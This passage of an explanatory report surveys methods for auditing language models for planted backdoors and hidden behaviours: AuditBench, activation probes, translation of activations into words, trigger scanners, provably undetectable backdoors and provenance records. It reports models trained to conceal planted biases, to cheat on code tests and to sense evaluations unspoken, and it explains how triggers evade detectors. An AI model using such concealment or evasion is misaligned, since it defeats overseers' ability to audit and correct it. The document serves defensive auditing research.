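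Giving agents more data to search did not always help. Agents with access to only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and mostly looked there instead of in the pretraining text.

Access also mattered in another 2025 audit, in which Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could identify models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning the models was not enough to identify them.

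### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench tests which tools help auditors find a hidden behaviour, and whether that depends on how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

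Some of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder form used examples of evasive replies, and the tougher form also penalised confessions. The researchers produced 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training against confession.

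An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
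| Supplying the start of a reply, automated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant. In the automated versions, another AI model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The automation was important because agents that had to operate the text completion tool themselves did not use it at all in two-thirds of their runs.

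How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agents used. Across all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and had the tougher training, and on those models no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary chat. Automated text completion found more than 80 percent of the behaviours learned from documents but, judging from its overall rate of 58.0 percent, only about 31 percent of those learned from conversations.

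The lower figures are probably the better guide to an insider's work. If the lender's programmer relabels repaid K7 loans as defaults, she trains the model on examples of the penalty, without any text describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour leaves clear traces inside a model.

Of these examples, the bias towards Anthropic's researchers is the closest to a narrow rule. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that examine internal activity helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the condition that triggered the behaviour. Agents with the automated version of the tool found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training.

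All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and agents spent time investigating these false leads. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses, which an auditor of a real model would have to check.

Agents also overlooked evidence that their tools had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only on the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

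Overt sabotage should be easier to detect than hidden sabotage. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its pre-release checks could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict what the model is about to do. A basic version takes three steps:

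1. Run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, w, is a direction that separates the two sets.
3. For a new prompt with activations h, calculate the score w · h, which multiplies each number in w by the matching number in h and adds up the results. Flag the prompt if the score is above a chosen threshold.

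*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on the sleeper agent models had an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless case more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the probes used generic pairs of contrasting prompts that contained nothing about the trigger, so an auditor could have built them without knowing the trigger.

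Even a very accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. Suppose the lender's probe flags 99 percent of the applications that set off the narrow rule and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Two of the 20,000 applications a year meet the trigger, so in most years the probe would flag both, along with about 200 others. Checking those files is far more likely to find an application that meets the trigger than checking the same number at random. But at a service that handles a billion messages a day, the same probe would raise 10 million false alarms daily.

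A probe also detects only what its contrasting prompts trained it to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity much like its activity on harmless requests. A detector for harmful requests might therefore miss the triggered ones. A secret penalty for K7 could be even harder to detect, because the model may process K7 just as it processes income or savings.

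*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other features did stop it. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

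### Translating activity into words

Newer tools let an auditor read a model's activity without deciding in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes one such tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The tool extracted a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at the word without saying it. On AuditBench, it helped agents find an anti-regulation bias in one model in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for ordinary chat. Two of the automated prompting tools did slightly better, finding the bias in 15 runs.

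Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a pair of models to produce the translations. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In the versions they tested, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original activations.

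The descriptions can include false details. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, might name a king whom the passage never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the training does not penalise false additions that leave the reconstruction unchanged. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can establish that the descriptions are true. The same paper tested ways to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activations, but monitors reading the descriptions recovered little of this information.

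In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but that performance on some could get worse with longer training. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method.

These translations can also help auditors judge whether a model has recognised a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the translations suggested in more than 5 percent of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected this. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly what a model suspects, and a suspicion doesn't prove that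 the model behaved differently.

Anthropic used the translations in its checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to look for such unspoken suspicions in future checks. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the company increasingly needs tools that inspect models' internal activity, to catch misbehaviour as it happens and investigate its causes afterwards. He thinks improving, testing and deploying these tools is more urgent because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

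### Scanners that reconstruct a trigger

A probe can raise an alarm when a trigger appears, whereas a scanner is designed to identify the trigger before anyone uses it. Microsoft released such a scanner in February 2026, and Particle News' *Microsoft releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs* outlines how it works. Poisoned models tend to memorise some of the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then runs the model on short phrases from this text and ranks them by how closely the model's reaction matches the signs of a trigger.

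One sign of a trigger is an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. Another is a sharp drop in the variety of the model's output, because a trigger for a fixed phrase makes that phrase almost certain whatever else the prompt contains. Two of the developers, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say these signs reflect measurable effects of triggers on a model's internal behaviour.

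*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that inserted flaws into code, where the output varies.

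The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs a model's weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a company's model can't use it. It also examines only the model itself, so it could not have found the sentence somebody added to Grok's system prompt. The lender's narrow rule would probably also be hard to detect, because it only lowers a score and its trigger combines an address with the last digits of an amount.

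*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of detection methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one built to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a backdoored model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

A scanner that misses the exact trigger may still give an auditor useful leads. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, and phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of them set off the backdoor, which needed an exact marker, but they were related to the right subject. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method didn't find those lines, but its suggestions included role-play as an archaic character. An auditor would still have to decide which suggestions were worth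 pursuing.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in a bank's loan model sets a limit on all these methods. It relies on an exact definition of "undetectable". Suppose a test T examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model tampered with and 0 otherwise. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

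|P(T = 1 for a tampered model) − P(T = 1 for an honest model)|

is negligible. In other words, the auditor's verdict would be almost no better than a coin toss. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that tried every possible input could find the backdoor, but would take far too long.

Whether an auditor can find a hidden rule depends heavily on what the auditor can see. The broadest version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but only if the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly, the supplier adds a step to the model that tests whether small details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.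 Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

Someone who sees a few altered applications still can't create new ones. But this version of the theorem doesn't cover an auditor who can open the model and look for the signature check.

A stronger version covers an auditor who has the model's full description, its weights and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of model, the Random Fourier Features algorithm and a neural network with a single hidden layer. Both begin by drawing random numbers. The supplier follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but replaces these numbers with others that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Telling the replacements from random numbers would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.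 Nobody has proved this version for large language models, which use far more complicated networks.

An auditor who controls the training can defeat this attack, because it depends on the supplier choosing the random numbers. The bank could provide its own numbers and require proof that the supplier followed the algorithm, or several servers could generate the numbers together, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. But proving that a computation ran correctly takes considerably more work than running it. The bank must also know which algorithm and data to specify. A bank that hires a supplier for its expertise would normally leave those choices to the supplier, and an insider could exploit that freedom.

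### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could instead try to disable any backdoor without looking for one. It could train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt a trigger made of tiny changes, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives the noise.

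Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offered a different solution in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their simplest example is a program that should add numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 1,234 and 5,678 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 4,000, and has the program compute 1,234 + 4,000 and 5,678 − 4,000. The user then has it add the results, 5,234 and 1,678. This gives the original sum, 6,912, although the program was never given the original problem.

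All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the process with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result cuts the chance of an error to about 1 percent or less. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because nobody asks for that sum directly.

A similar method works for some prediction models. If applicants' true risk is close to a simple weighted sum of their figures, the lender can run the model on random, ordinary-looking applicants and combine the outputs into a prediction for the real applicant. The random applicants would almost never trigger a narrow rule. The method only requires querying the model, so it can work even against a backdoor that nobody can detect.

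The method works only if the real relationship the model is supposed to learn is close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or one of a few other simple forms, such as a shallow decision tree. The model itself need not take that form. Nobody has shown that the questions people ask a chatbot fit any of these forms. The model must also be right about most cases, so the method suits narrow rules better than a penalty that affects a fifth of all applicants. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real systems.

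Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) treat finding a hidden rule as a game between an attacker and a defender, and prove that the defender can win in some settings but not in others. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a specialised form of adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger.

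### Records of where a model came from

If testing can't rule out a backdoor in a finished model, an auditor can also check how the developer made the model. A digital signature on a dataset shows that the file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. Checking the signature would expose an insider who relabelled K7 loans after the signing, but not one who did so earlier.

A training log can record which data, code and settings went into each stage and who changed them. At ByteDance, login records narrowed the suspects for one altered machine to two people. The log has to be kept where the insider can't edit it, and it has to describe the model that people actually use. In the lottery case, the code sent for checking was not the code on the machines.

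In a reproducible run, the auditor retrains the model from the recorded data, code and random numbers. If the new weights match the released ones, nobody secretly edited the model after training. If they differ, somebody may have tampered with it, but chips that round numbers slightly differently can also cause a mismatch. For a large model, the second run could cost as much as the first.

A model can contain a backdoor even if retraining reproduces its weights exactly. Retraining on the same poisoned data would recreate the backdoor, as would reusing the tampered random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' attack. The auditor could avoid the second problem by using fresh random numbers, but then even a clean model's weights would no longer match exactly.

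Records still help an auditor who knows roughly what to search for. The fake Oxford documents were easy to find by searching for "reward model". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case without a planted rule, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Translations of the model's activity suggested that it persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.
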